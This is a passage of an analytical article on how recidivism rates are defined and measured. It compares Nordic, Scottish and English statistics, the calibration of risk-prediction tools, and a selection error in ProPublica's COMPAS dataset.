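Norway's registers cover everyone the justice system has dealt with, so researchers can recalculate the reoffending rate under different rules. In *Pick a number*, a discussion paper from Norway's statistics office, Andersen and Skardhamar varied the group they followed, the event they counted and the length of follow-up. The share of people who reoffended ranged from 9% to 53%.

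*A Systematic Review of Criminal Recidivism Rates Worldwide* (Fazel and Wolf, 2015) reports two-year recidivism rates from 14% to 42%, depending on whether the cohort consists of people arrested, convicted or imprisoned, and on which of those three events counts as recidivism. These choices account for 28 points of the full range, and shorter and longer follow-up windows account for the other 16.

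As in the US cohorts, the rate for any one group is lowest when it counts new prison sentences over the shortest window, and highest when it counts new arrests or charges over the longest. The effect of the choice of group is harder to predict. *Recidivism Norway Part 5*, an unsigned English translation of a Norwegian text about a very similar test, gives rates ranging from 10% for people charged by police and followed for one year to 55% for released prisoners followed for four. An unsigned translation is weak evidence, but the pattern is expected, since people who have been to prison usually have longer records than people who have only been charged.

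Norway's official 20% reconviction rate covers released prisoners, the group with the highest risk, but still falls in the lower part of the two-year range because so few events count toward it. According to the abstract of the journal version of *Pick a Number*, the results could be used either to support or to debunk the idea that the Nordic countries combine mild punishment with low reoffending.

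### What the international reviews found

Fazel and Wolf searched for recidivism rates worldwide and found them for 18 countries. Of the 20 countries with the largest prison populations, only the United States and the United Kingdom (England and Wales) published rates the reviewers could use. Yukhnenko, Sridhar and Fazel updated this review in *A systematic review of criminal recidivism rates worldwide* (2020, first published in 2019). They widened the search to the 50 largest prison populations and found rates for 23 countries, ten of them among the 50. In *Criminal recidivism rates globally* (2023), Yukhnenko, Farouki and Fazel found rates for 33 countries, but still only ten of the 50.

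Several other countries, including Russia, India and Thailand, had figures for how many current prisoners had earlier convictions. These resemble base rates, but they describe the people in prison on one day, with no follow-up window or time at risk. They leave out everyone who went to prison and never returned, so Yukhnenko and colleagues excluded them.

The most common measure in all three reviews was reconviction within two years. The table gives the lowest and highest two-year rates for each outcome in the 2020 review.

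| Outcome within two years | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest | 24% (Singapore) | 60% (United States) |
| Reconviction | 20% (Norway) | 63% (Denmark) |
| Return to prison | 14% (Oregon) | 45% (Australia) |

In the 2023 review, two-year reconviction rates for released prisoners ran from 18% in Norway to 55% in Australia.

None of the reviewers combined these rates into a weighted average through meta-analysis. Such an average is meaningful only if the studies measure roughly the same thing, but these differ. In France, follow-up starts in the calendar year after the conviction and may overlap with time in prison. Quebec excludes breaches of parole and probation. The Dutch figures count cases once criminal proceedings begin, even without a verdict. Many agencies also publish a percentage without the cohort size, which is needed to calculate the weights.

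The ranking of countries can reverse when the outcome changes, and this happens even between states in one country. The 2020 review reports three two-year rates each for Oregon and North Carolina. Oregon has higher rates of re-arrest (51% against 48%) and reconviction (36% against 26%), but a lower rate of return to prison (14% against 21%).

### How the finalisation period works

Many of the differences between countries concern how long courts have to reach a verdict. Suppose a woman leaves prison on 1 March 2021 and her two-year window closes on 1 March 2023. She commits a burglary on 1 December 2022, prosecutors charge her in January, and a court convicts her on 1 August 2023, five months after the window closes.

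| Rule | Examples | Does the burglary count? |
|---|---|---|
| Offence and conviction must both fall inside the window | Norway, Finland, Germany, France, New Zealand | No |
| Offence inside the window, conviction within a fixed time after it closes | Sweden (three years), Quebec (two years), England and Wales (six months) | Yes |
| Offence inside the window, conviction within two years of the offence | Ireland | Yes |
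| Proceedings must start inside the window and not end in acquittal | Netherlands, Latvia | Yes |

To use a finalisation period, an analyst lists the offences that people committed inside the window, waits for the extra time to pass, then checks the court records and keeps the offences that ended in a conviction. The extra time is only for courts to reach convictions, and offences committed during it do not count. If the woman had committed the burglary on 2 March 2023, it would not count under any of the rules, however quickly a court convicted her. The result is still called a "two-year rate", although in Sweden it may rest on five or more years of records.

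Without extra time for the courts to reach verdicts, a two-year rate misses some of the later offences. A burglary in the first week leaves the courts nearly two years, while one in the last week leaves them a few days. If every case took eight months, the rate would include only offences from the first 16 months. Two countries with identical reoffending would therefore have different rates if one had slower courts. Court delays during the pandemic probably lowered the rate in Finland, which fell from 33% for people released in 2019 to 28% for those released in 2020. Kristoffersen (2024), in *Correctional Statistics of Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden 2018–2022*, notes that slower handling of criminal cases may have contributed to the fall. In a 2023 review, Yukhnenko and colleagues found reports from nine countries of lower recidivism during the pandemic, which they attribute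 to court delays and to fewer opportunities for crime under lockdown.

Allowing extra time for convictions delays publication. Brå, Sweden's crime prevention council, allows three years for reoffending and three more for convictions in its final statistics, so its *Återfall i brott* (2018) covers a cohort from 2011. Brå also publishes preliminary statistics that allow one year for each. Statistics Norway (2026) has built a measure with separate periods for offending and for registering the penalty, and gives examples for one, two and three years. Follow-up starts when a person receives the penalty, so people sentenced to prison may spend part of it in prison.

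### Why Denmark's rate doubled

Fazel and Wolf reported a two-year reconviction rate of 29% for people released in Denmark in 2005. In the 2020 review, the rate was 63% for people released in 2013. Sweden's rate rose from 43% for the 2005 cohort to 61% for the 2011 cohort. Yukhnenko and colleagues attribute both increases to new ways of measuring and reporting. Both countries' new rates allow extra time for convictions, and Denmark's also excludes people under 20.

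The age limit can't explain any of the increase. Young people generally have higher rates, as in the US cohorts, so removing them should have lowered the Danish figure.

The new Danish series makes it possible to estimate how much of the 34-point rise in the rate could have come from the extra court time. Of the people released in 2013, 36% committed an offence within six months that led to a conviction, 51% did so within a year and 63% within two years. If convictions also had to fall inside the two years, everyone who offended in the first year would still have at least another year in which to be convicted. If no case took longer than that, all of the 51% would still count, and the extra time could have added at most 12 points.

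| Two-year reconviction rate | Denmark | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Released in 2005, Nordic definition | 29% | 43% |
| National series (released 2013 in Denmark, 2011 in Sweden) | 63% | 61% |
| People in the national series who offended in the first year | 51% | 51% |
| Most that extra court time could have added | 12 points | 10 points |
| Rise left to explain | 22 points | 8 points |
| Released in 2018, Nordic definition | 32% | 32% |

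Some cases take longer than a year, so the estimates of 12 and 10 points are not strict limits. But even if Danish cases took up to 18 months, the 36% who offended in the first six months would all have had time for a verdict, and that is already more than 29%.

Most of the remaining rise probably comes from differences in which penalties count as reconviction. The 29% and 43% are from *Retur*, which leaves out fines and unsupervised suspended sentences, while the newer rates come from each country's general conviction statistics. Fazel and Wolf had already found a separate Swedish report that included fines and put the rate at 66%. Statistics Denmark's *Recidivism* series also existed long before the 2020 review, with a first cohort from 2007. The reviewers had therefore switched from one series to another, and both still exist. Kristoffersen continues the Nordic one, in which Denmark's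 rate was between 30% and 34% for every year of release from 2016 to 2020, close to its 2005 level. Sweden's was between 31% and 33%, about ten points lower than in 2005. Swedish reoffending therefore appears to have risen sharply between the first two reviews, although it fell under the more consistent definition.

The 2023 review used the Nordic figures again, so the three reviews, in order, report 29%, 63% and 32% for Denmark. A risk tool calibrated to the national series would predict about twice as many recidivists as one calibrated to the Nordic series, for much the same group of people.

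### Errors in the reviews

The reviewers who compiled these inconsistent sources also made mistakes. In their 2020 review, Yukhnenko and colleagues label the American cohort released in 2005 "federal", but this cohort, which the Bureau of Justice Statistics followed for nine years, contains only state prisoners. Their main results table correctly lists its 60% two-year rate as an arrest rate, but a second table includes it among reconviction rates. Fazel and Wolf had given the correct reconviction rate, 36%. Using that figure would move the United States from near the top of the second table, just below Denmark and Sweden, to level with Finland.

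The 2023 table of reconviction rates has a similar error. It lists the Bureau's arrest rates for the 2012 American cohort, so its five-year figure is 70.8% instead of 54.4%.

The 2020 review also gives Denmark's extra court time as three years in one table and one year in another. Statistics Denmark describes its series as a count of people who commit another offence within two years, which is compatible with either figure. One year is more likely, because the review cites figures published in 2018. For people who left prison in December 2013, the two-year window ended in December 2015, and three more years would have run until the end of 2018.

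Reviews have labelled Singapore's outcome measure inconsistently. The country's prison service counts people who are detained again, or convicted and imprisoned again, for a new offence. Fazel and Wolf listed this as reconviction, as does the 2023 review, but the 2020 review lists it as re-arrest in one table and reconviction in another. The 2020 review also reports Singapore's rate as the lowest re-arrest rate, giving it as 24% in the text and 26% in the abstract.

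In a 2023 review, Yukhnenko and colleagues took Denmark's reconviction rate after prison from Nordic statistics and its rate after a community sentence from national statistics. As a result, Denmark appears to have a higher rate after a community sentence (about 46%) than after prison (32%). In Chile, where both rates come from the same agency, the rate is 10% after a community sentence and 39% after prison. The reviewers warn against comparing the two groups, mainly because the people in them differ, but in the Danish case the definitions differ as well.

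### The reporting checklist

To reduce this confusion, Fazel and Wolf proposed a checklist for agencies that publish recidivism rates. An agency should state whom it includes and leaves out, how long it follows people, how it defines recidivism, and other minimum details that a foreign reader needs to interpret the rate. It should concentrate on adults, because the age of criminal responsibility varies, and give results separately by age and gender. Agencies had not adopted researchers' earlier guidelines, which Fazel and Wolf thought aimed at transparency without recommending a best practice. They invited justice departments to send in completed checklists and planned a first international report for 2018, with a new one every three years.

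Yukhnenko, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Recidivism rates in individuals receiving community sentences*, extended the checklist to people serving sentences outside prison. Their review of 19 countries showed why agencies need to report how they treat fines. When Northern Ireland added people whose only penalty was a fine to its cohort, the two-year reconviction rate fell from 26% to 19%, because those people were rarely reconvicted. Counting a fine as a new conviction, as in the Swedish report with the 66% rate, raises the rate. "Including fines" can therefore describe a choice that lowers the rate or one that raises it. Some countries also start counting when a community sentence begins and others when it ends, and counting from the end leaves out every breach of the sentence's conditions.

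There is little sign that countries have adopted the checklist. The later reviews name no agency that reports by it, and reviewers still collected rates by searching databases and government websites. Northern Ireland did adopt the criteria used in England and Wales, which made their figures more alike. By 2023, England and Wales, Ireland, Austria and Australia regularly published enough detail about crime, courts and sentences for others to analyse the factors behind their rates. But the most common flaw in the studies that Yukhnenko and colleagues collected that year was a missing cohort size, one of the easiest things for an agency to provide. If agencies did follow the checklist, readers could see that Norway leaves out fines and Sweden's national series includes them, but they still couldn't convert one rate into the other. For that, an agency has to publish several rates from the same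 records, as Andersen and Skardhamar did.

### Whether Norway's rate is really lower

The best evidence for a real difference comes from the Nordic statistics, because the five prison services agreed on a definition.

| Year of release | Norway | Denmark | Finland | Iceland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 20% | 29% | 36% | 27% | 43% |
| 2016 | 22% | 34% | 35% | 20% | 33% |
| 2018 | 19% | 32% | 33% | 21% | 32% |
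| 2020 | 16% | 31% | 28% | 21% | 33% |

Norway's rate was at least ten percentage points below those of Denmark, Finland and Sweden in each of the three later years. Iceland's rates are too unstable to rank because they rest on only 20 to 43 reconvictions a year. Kristoffersen warns that the countries are hard to compare exactly and that readers should be cautious about the differences. Police reform in 2017 and the pandemic may have lowered the later Norwegian rates, but the gap already existed in 2016. Norway leaves out people without a valid national identity number. If many of them are foreigners who leave the country after prison and so can't be reconvicted in Norway, excluding them would raise its rate.

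Countries that agree on a definition of reconviction can still differ in sentencing. Graunbøl and colleagues point out that the same offence can lead to prison in one Nordic country and to a fine or an unsupervised suspended sentence in another, and they reject using their rates to measure how well prison services work. If Norwegian courts fined more people whom Swedish courts would put under supervision, Norway's rate would be lower even if people behaved the same. Andersen and Skardhamar's results make it less likely that sentencing fully explains Norway's lower rate. Their highest rate for Norway under any combination of counting rules was 53%, and their highest over two years was 42%, while the Danish and Swedish national series reach 63% and 61% in two years. These counts may still treat minor offences differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

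The people in prison may also differ between countries. Yukhnenko and colleagues pooled seven studies that broke recidivism down by the original offence, which was possible because each ratio compares people within one country, under one set of rules. People sentenced for property offences were 1.49 times as likely to reoffend as those sentenced for violence. The ratio was 1.11 for drug offences, 0.67 for traffic offences and 0.53 for sexual offences. In autumn 2018, 21% of sentenced prisoners in Norway were there for sexual offences, compared with 8% in Sweden. Applying the ratios to each country's prisoners, and treating all other offences like violence, gives Norway an expected rate about 7% lower than Sweden's, or roughly 30% compared with Sweden's 32%. Norway's actual rate was 19%. The calculation is rough, because the mix of prisoners on a given day differs from the mix of people released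 over a year, but offence mix seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

Norway doesn't seem to imprison unusually low-risk people either. In 2018 it released about 81 prisoners per 100,000 residents, compared with 78 in Sweden and 85 in Denmark. Finland released only about 50 and gave longer sentences on average, so people leaving Finnish prisons may be a more selected, higher-risk group.

Yukhnenko and colleagues suggest that Norway's low recidivism may also reflect its low rate of recorded property crime. The four larger Nordic countries have similar homicide rates, but in 2018 Norway recorded about 1,750 property crimes per 100,000 people, while the other three recorded between 3,750 and 5,300. Property offenders have the highest recidivism rates, so a country with less theft should have less recidivism. The reviewers can't tell whether Norwegians steal less, report fewer thefts,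 or have police who investigate fewer of them, and only the first would make people who leave Norwegian prisons less likely to offend.

The same review found that, across a dozen countries, higher rates of imprisonment, homicide and robbery went with higher reconviction rates, whereas Fazel and Wolf had seen no obvious relationship with imprisonment. But the review gave larger cohorts more weight, and by a rough calculation the 408,300 Americans account for about three quarters of the total weight, so the result depends heavily on how the United States compares with the other countries. The American rate is also in doubt, because the review gives it as 32.1% in this analysis and 52.9% in its table of reconviction rates.

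People who leave prison in Norway probably return to the correctional system less often than those who leave prison in Denmark, Finland or Sweden, by perhaps ten percentage points or more. That doesn't show that Norwegian prisons cause the difference, and it doesn't support the comparison with Britain, where follow-up is shorter, courts have extra time to convict and fines can count. Such choices can change how countries rank. Sweden's 2005 rate is 43% by the Nordic definition, which is lower than the 59% in England and Wales, but its rate is 66% when fines are included.

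## Reoffending statistics in England, Wales and Scotland

Scotland has its own courts and criminal records, and publishes its reoffending figures separately from those of England and Wales. Both main measures follow people for one year, but Scottish statisticians go by the date of the new conviction, while those in England and Wales go by the date of the new offence. This difference affects the figures when a court deals with an old offence after a newer one.

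### Convictions for older offences

Suppose a man steals a bicycle in January and smashes a shop window in March. A court convicts him of vandalism in June and fines him, and another court convicts him of the theft in September. Under the Scottish rules, the June conviction is his index conviction, and his follow-up year starts on the day of that sentence. The September conviction falls within that year, so he counts as reconvicted, although he has committed no offence since March. Under the definitions in the Scottish Government's *Reconviction Rates in Scotland*, which covers people who left custody or received a non-custodial sentence in 2009-10, the September conviction is a pseudo-reconviction because the theft came before the index conviction.

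Pseudo-reconvictions happen when someone has several cases open at once, so they are more common among people who offend often, such as young people and thieves. They are less common among people who leave prison after a long sentence, probably because the courts have dealt with their other cases by then and follow-up starts only at release. Counting pseudo-reconvictions can therefore raise the reconviction rate for people given fines, but it hardly changes the rate for people given long sentences.

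The Scottish Government has not removed these cases from its main figures, although that is the obvious remedy, so its one-year rate for 2009-10, 30.1%, includes them. For rates without them, the report refers readers to earlier publications and advises caution.

The reason is a second error in the opposite direction. Scotland allows no finalisation period, so its rate misses late convictions. Suppose 1,000 people enter a cohort. Within a year, 250 of them commit an offence and are convicted of it. Another 40 commit an offence in that year but are convicted too late to count. A further 45 commit no new offence but are convicted of an old one. The published rate would be 29.5% (250 plus 45), while 29% (250 plus 40) actually committed an offence that year that led to a conviction. Removing only the 45 would lower the rate to 25%. The two errors need not be as close in size as they are here,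 but correcting only the first leaves the rate too low whenever there are late convictions.

At the time of the 2009-10 report, the Scottish Government was looking into a measure like the one in England and Wales, which corrects both errors. Its report on the 2020-21 cohort still uses conviction dates and repeats the argument almost word for word. A separate dataset gives the rates without pseudo-reconvictions.

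Late updates to the records also change the Scottish rates. The rate for 2008-09 was 31.0% when first published and 31.5% a year later. The first published rate for 2009-10 was 1.4 points below the revised 2008-09 rate, but 0.9 points below the original one.

### Proven reoffending in England and Wales

The Ministry of Justice's *Guide to proven reoffending statistics* (2026) defines a proven reoffence as an offence that someone commits within a year of entering the cohort and that leads to a conviction or caution within that year or the next six months. A caution is a formal police warning to someone who admits an offence. People enter the cohort when they leave custody, receive a non-custodial sentence or receive a caution.

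Under this rule, an old offence does not count, however late the conviction, but a late conviction for a new offence counts if it comes within the extra six months. The table shows how both countries' rules apply to the man in the example, whose follow-up year runs from June to June, with three possible later thefts added.

| Offence and conviction | Scotland | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Theft in January, conviction in September of the same year | Counts | Does not count |
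| Theft the following February, conviction in May | Counts | Counts |
| Theft the following April, conviction in October | Does not count | Counts |
| Theft the following April, conviction the January after that | Does not count | Does not count |

The ministry leaves out breaches of court orders, both as index offences and as reoffences, because it wants to count only new offences. This avoids the difficulty that technical violations cause in the US figures. The ministry also counts only offences that the police prosecute, so benefit fraud, which the Department for Work and Pensions prosecutes, is poorly covered. The police computer also leaves out many motoring offences.

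The six months allowed for a conviction are enough only if the courts keep pace. For someone who entered the cohort in December 2018, an offence counted if it was committed by December 2019 and led to a conviction by June 2020, three months into the first pandemic lockdown. The rate therefore began to fall among people who had entered the cohort more than a year before the pandemic. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice in numbers* (2026) shows a drop from 28.1% for October to December 2018 to 23.1% for the same months of 2020. As in the other countries whose rates fell during the pandemic, court delays probably explain only part of the drop.

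The April to June 2020 cohort is an exception, with a rate of 29.0%. Courts heard far fewer cases in those months, so the cohort probably included an unusually large share of people leaving prison, who reoffend more than people with fines or cautions.

### Shorter cohorts and new records

Until 2017, each cohort covered twelve months, and a person who entered it several times counted once. The Ministry of Justice then changed to three-month cohorts, partly to match the system under which it paid private probation companies by results. An annual figure now combines four quarterly cohorts, so someone who enters all four counts four times. The ministry's *How the measure of proven reoffending has changed and the effect* (2017) gives figures from both methods for April 2014 to March 2015.

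| | One twelve-month cohort | Four three-month cohorts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 477,393 | 557,726 | 80,333 |
| Entries followed by a proven reoffence | 120,771 | 167,316 | 46,545 |
| Reoffending rate | 25.3% | 30.0% | 4.7 points |
| Proven reoffences | 390,192 | 614,038 | 223,846 |

The change in method raised the rate by 4.7 percentage points without any change in behaviour. Each person's first entry in the year is the same under both methods, so the additional 80,333 entries are almost all second, third and fourth appearances. A reoffence followed 58% of these, compared with 25.3% of first entries. US release cohorts similarly overrepresent people who often return to prison.

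Reoffences grew even faster, partly because the follow-up years now overlap. If a woman enters the cohort in February and again in May, a theft she commits in November counts once for each entry. Many of the 223,846 additional reoffences are therefore offences the old method had already counted.

The new method also changes the effect of pseudo-reconvictions, which can now slightly lower the reoffending rate. The man who smashed the window enters the April to June cohort with his June conviction and the July to September cohort with his September conviction for the old theft. The theft counts as a new index offence, not a reoffence, so if he doesn't reoffend, he adds two entries to the annual denominator and none to the numerator.

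The second change came with the October 2015 cohort, when the ministry began taking its records of adult releases and court orders from nDelius, the probation service's case management system. It estimates that this raised the rate by about 0.5 points, roughly a ninth of the effect of the shorter cohorts. The increase was largest among people who had served less than twelve months in prison, possibly because they had recently begun to receive compulsory supervision and so were easier to track. Analysts also have to match each person to a record on the Police National Computer, and they leave out anyone they cannot match. They matched over 90% of people in late 2016, compared with between 50% and 90% under the old sources from 2000 to 2012.

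The ministry has recalculated earlier years with three-month cohorts, so the switch to those cohorts causes no jump in its current series. Comparisons between periods before and after October 2015 are still uncertain by about half a percentage point because the data source changed. A rate of around 25% in a publication from before October 2017 needs nearly five percentage points added before it can be compared with a current rate.

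### Adjusting for who is in the cohort

The reoffending rate can change because the people entering the cohort have changed. For adults, the ministry therefore publishes a second rate, which it adjusts with the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS), a tool that predicts reoffending from age, gender and criminal history. The baseline year is 2011:

Adjusted rate = raw rate + (average score in 2011 − average score in the cohort)

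In 2011, the average score was 33.4 and the reoffending rate was 30.2%. For adults in 2014/15, the average score was 33.7 and the raw rate was 28.9%, so their adjusted rate is 28.9 + (33.4 − 33.7), or 28.6%. Judging by their scores, these adults were slightly more likely to reoffend than those in 2011, so the adjustment increases the fall since 2011 from 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

Changes in the mix can be much larger for smaller groups. In the Ministry of Justice's *Proven Reoffending Statistics Quarterly Bulletin, July to September 2024* (2026), the reoffending rate of adults leaving custody fell from 44.0% to 40.6% in a single quarter. That September, the government had begun to release some prisoners after 40% of their sentence instead of half, so more people with long sentences were leaving. The rate was 68.2% for people with sentences under twelve months and 22.9% for everyone else,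 which implies that people with short sentences made up about 39% of releases. If each group's rate was the same in the previous quarter, a share of about 47% would have produced the 44.0%, so the change in mix could explain the whole fall. OGRS does not use sentence length, so it can correct for such a shift only as far as the two groups differ in age, gender or criminal history.

### Seven years of follow-up

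The Ministry of Justice's *Exploratory Analysis of Proven Reoffending Rates by Follow-Up Period* (January 2026) calculates the rate over nine follow-up periods for everyone who entered the cohorts between April 2016 and March 2017. Each period is followed by six extra months for convictions and cautions.

| Length of window | Children | Adults | Whole cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 18.3% | 13.7% | 14.0% |
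| 6 months | 28.6% | 20.4% | 21.0% |
| 1 year | 41.0% | 28.6% | 29.4% |
| 2 years | 52.6% | 37.5% | 38.6% |
| 3 years | 59.1% | 42.5% | 43.7% |
| 4 years | 63.2% | 45.9% | 47.1% |
| 5 years | 65.9% | 48.4% | 49.6% |
| 6 years | 67.9% | 50.4% | 51.6% |
| 7 years | 69.4% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

Just over half of those who reoffended within seven years did so in the first year. From about the fourth year, the follow-up period includes lockdowns and court delays, which probably lowered the later rates.

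The ministry concludes that the one-year rate is a reliable indicator, because groups with high rates at one year generally still have high rates at seven. Adults with an index offence of robbery follow this pattern only loosely. Their rate was below the adult average at three months (9.9% against 13.7%), slightly above it at one year (30.7% against 28.6%), and 20 points above it at seven years (72.6% against 52.0%). Differences between groups can also shrink over time. At one year, adults who had served six months or less were more than seven times as likely to have reoffended as those who had served over ten years (66.9% against 8.9%). At seven years, they were about two and a half times as likely (85.5% against 33.5%). A tool that uses sentence length to predict reoffending would therefore need to weight it differently for each follow-up period.

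The 12% of reoffenders who each committed 20 or more offences over the seven years accounted for 47% of the total of 2.3 million offences. That total counts some offences more than once, because the annual cohort includes some people up to four times, along with their reoffences.

### The newest rates

The latest rate, which the Ministry of Justice published on 29 October 2026, is 30.1% for people who entered the cohort between October and December 2024. It is the highest since the July to September 2014 cohort. Part of the seven-point rise since late 2020 is probably due to the courts working through more cases, so that more convictions fall within the 18 months. Early releases and less probation supervision may also have affected the rate, and the ministry says it cannot separate these effects.

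In the bulletin for the previous quarter, the cohort was about 87,000 people, of whom 29.9% reoffended (29.7% of adults and 33.3% of children). Those who reoffended committed an average of 5.11 offences, up from 3.67 in 2014/15.

The newest rate for England and Wales happens to equal Scotland's for 2009-10, but the two are measured very differently. Scotland counts each person once in a twelve-month cohort, leaves out people whose only penalty came from the police or prosecutors, and counts only court convictions as reconvictions. If three-month cohorts still raise the rate by as much as they did in 2014/15, the newest rate for England and Wales would be about 25% with a twelve-month cohort.

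### Testing the prediction tools

Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use several tools that predict different outcomes. In *Revalidation*, Craik, Han and colleagues (2024) tested these tools on people who began a community sentence or left prison under supervision between July and December 2018. The researchers counted offences committed in the first two years if they led to a conviction or caution by 2 November 2022. This allowed about two further years, instead of six months, for cases to be resolved.

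The base rate depends heavily on the outcome measured. The study's technical appendix, the Ministry of Justice's *Revalidation* (2024), reports that 45.1% of the 81,258 people had any proven reoffence, 27.6% a violent one, 1.6% a serious non-sexual violent one, and 0.4% a sexual offence involving contact with a victim. The next table compares the average predicted and observed rates for five tools then in use and for OGRS4/G, the newer version of OGRS that the ministry uses for its adjusted rates but had not introduced for individual assessments.

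| Tool | Outcome within two years | People tested | Predicted | Observed | Predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGRS3 | Any offence | 77,870 | 50.3% | 46.5% | 1.08 |
| OGRS4/G | Any offence | 77,870 | 51.4% | 46.5% | 1.11 |
| Violence predictor (OVP1) | Any non-sexual violence | 42,408 | 36.9% | 36.7% | 1.01 |
| Risk of Serious Recidivism (RSR) | Serious violence or serious sexual offence | 77,870 | 1.76% | 2.19% | 0.80 |
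| Sexual predictor (OSP/C) | Contact sexual offence | 5,921 | 1.05% | 2.16% | 0.49 |
| Sexual predictor (OSP/I) | Offence involving indecent images of children | 5,921 | 0.84% | 1.50% | 0.56 |

Craik and colleagues describe OGRS3 as well calibrated and RSR as slightly miscalibrated, although OGRS3 is off by 3.8 percentage points and RSR by only 0.4. They compare odds instead of percentages, and treat a change in the odds of less than about 25% as negligible. This makes sense for rare outcomes, where a gap of a few tenths of a percentage point can be a large share of the risk. But an agency estimating how many people will reoffend would be off by about 3,000 people with OGRS3 and about 340 with RSR.

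The overall average also combines two groups with different results. Just over half of the people tested had a full assessment under OASys, the system that staff use to record problems such as drug misuse or lack of housing. For them, OGRS3 predicted a rate of 58.4%, close to the observed 57.4%. Subtracting this group from the total leaves 34,559 people, with a predicted rate of about 40% and an observed rate of about 33%. By Craik and colleagues' thresholds, that would be a small miscalibration.

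Errors of this kind could also affect the adjusted reoffending rate. A constant overestimate would cancel out when the ministry subtracts one average score from another, but OGRS4/G's overestimate is not constant. Its predicted rates for the medium and very high bands were 44 percentage points apart (37.2% and 81.6%), while the observed rates were 49 points apart (30.8% and 79.8%). If people moved from one band to the other, the adjustment would correct for slightly less than the real change in risk. When the average score changes by only 0.3, as in 2014/15, this makes almost no difference.

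RSR's underestimate comes almost entirely from sexual offences. The tool adds a risk of serious violence to two sexual risks, which it scores only for men with a record of sexual offending. Its estimate for serious violence was nearly exact. About 200 of the 75,337 people without a sexual risk score had a proven contact sexual offence within two years, compared with about 130 of the 5,921 men with a score, so most people with this outcome had no sexual risk score.

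Even among men with a score, the observed rates of sexual reoffending were about twice the predicted ones. The longer wait for convictions may account for part of the gap. RSR's developers seem to have allowed about one year for convictions, and Craik and colleagues allowed roughly twice as long, which would include more of the cases that take longest to reach a verdict. The Ministry of Justice also published a companion paper on recent changes in offending patterns as possible causes. OSP/I, the predictor for offences involving indecent images, still ranked the men very well, with a concordance index (a version of the AUC that allows for people who leave the study early) of 0.857. But in its high-risk band, the observed rate was 15.5%, compared with a predicted 5.8%.

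The pandemic and time spent in prison probably lowered the observed rates in the test. Craik and colleagues chose people from 2018 to avoid the effects of the pandemic, but the two-year windows ended between July and December 2020, so all included lockdown months. Many people also spent part of the window in prison. About one in five went back to prison, on recall or for something else, without first committing a serious offence, half of them within 72 days. The rates in the table keep these people in the denominator, although they had little time in which to reoffend.

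The results were worse for people partway through supervision. Craik and colleagues repeated the test on everyone under probation supervision on 30 June 2018, some of whom had gone many months without a new offence. OGRS3 does not account for that time, and it overestimated the two-year reoffending rate by 17.1 percentage points in its high band. OGRS4/G lowers the score for each month without a new offence, and its largest overestimate in any band was 7.1 percentage points.

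## COMPAS in Broward County, Florida

People outside government can also test a risk tool if they can get the scores and the court records. In May 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from Northpointe, now called equivant. COMPAS gives each person scores from 1 to 10 based on a survey of more than 130 questions, some of which staff answer from official records. ProPublica compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. It also published its data, which became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on the fairness of algorithms. The two-year base rate in that dataset, 45.1%, is about nine percentage points too high.

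### How ProPublica built the cohort

Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, started with the scores of all 18,610 people the county screened in 2013 and 2014. Broward uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to hold in jail before trial, so they discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people. The index event is the screening, which usually happens the day a person enters jail or the day after.

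To find out who reoffended, the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, up to 1 April 2016, from the county court clerk's website. They linked these to the scores by name and date of birth, and found wrong links in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. They also collected jail and prison records to subtract time in custody. The clerk's records cover only Broward, so an arrest in Miami, in the next county, does not count.

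The score data did not show which arrest had led to each screening. Larson and colleagues therefore looked for a case with an arrest or charge date within 30 days of the screening, and removed people who had none. This step separates the arrest that led to the screening from any reoffence. Suppose police arrest a man on 1 March, the jail screens him on 2 March, and police arrest him for a new theft on 20 March. Both arrests fall within the 30 days, and an analyst who linked the screening to the second one would fail to count it as a reoffence.

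Larson and colleagues counted a person as a reoffender if they were booked into jail for an offence committed after the index offence. They left out traffic tickets, some breaches of municipal ordinances, arrests for missing a court hearing, and charges for offences from before the screening. The last exclusion removes the American equivalent of pseudo-reconvictions. Because the Broward rate excludes arrests for missed hearings, it is narrower than the Bureau of Justice Statistics' arrest rates, which include them. For violent reoffending, Larson and colleagues used the FBI's definition of violent crime, which covers murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault. They chose a two-year window because Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score as a prediction of a new misdemeanor or felony within two years.

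### The people kept only because they reoffended

The records end on 1 April 2016, so anyone screened after 1 April 2014 has less than two years of records after screening. ProPublica kept a person in its two-year file if the records covered at least two years outside jail and prison, or if the person had reoffended within two years.

Among people screened after 1 April 2014, the rule keeps all the known reoffenders and nobody else, although it looks reasonable for any one person. Suppose the jail screens two women on 1 October 2014. Police arrest the first in February 2015, so the rule keeps her because she has reoffended within two years, whatever happens later. The second has no new arrest by April 2016, but her two-year window has six months left, so her outcome is unknown and the rule drops her.

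Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found the error by sorting the people in the file by screening date.

| Date of screening | Two-year rate in ProPublica's file |
|---|---|
| January to March 2013 | 38.4% |
| April to June 2013 | 35.4% |
| July to September 2013 | 35.5% |
| October to December 2013 | 35.3% |
| January to March 2014 | 35.2% |
| April to June 2014 | 99.1% |
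| July to December 2014 | 100% |

The rate for April to June 2014 falls just short of 100% because the file includes non-reoffenders from the first day of April. Of the 7,214 people in the file, 3,251, or 45.1%, reoffended within two years. But 998 of those reoffenders were screened after 1 April 2014. Barenstein applied the same cutoff date to everyone and found that 2,253 of the remaining 6,216 people, or 36.2%, had reoffended.

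Suppose 600 people have full two-year windows and 216 of them, or 36%, reoffend. The jail screens another 300 people too late for a full window, and police arrest 80 of them before the records end. ProPublica's rule adds the 80 and drops the other 220, so the rate rises to 296 out of 680, or 43.5%. Keeping all 300 would make the rate too low, at 296 out of 900, or 33%, because some of the 220 will reoffend after the records end.

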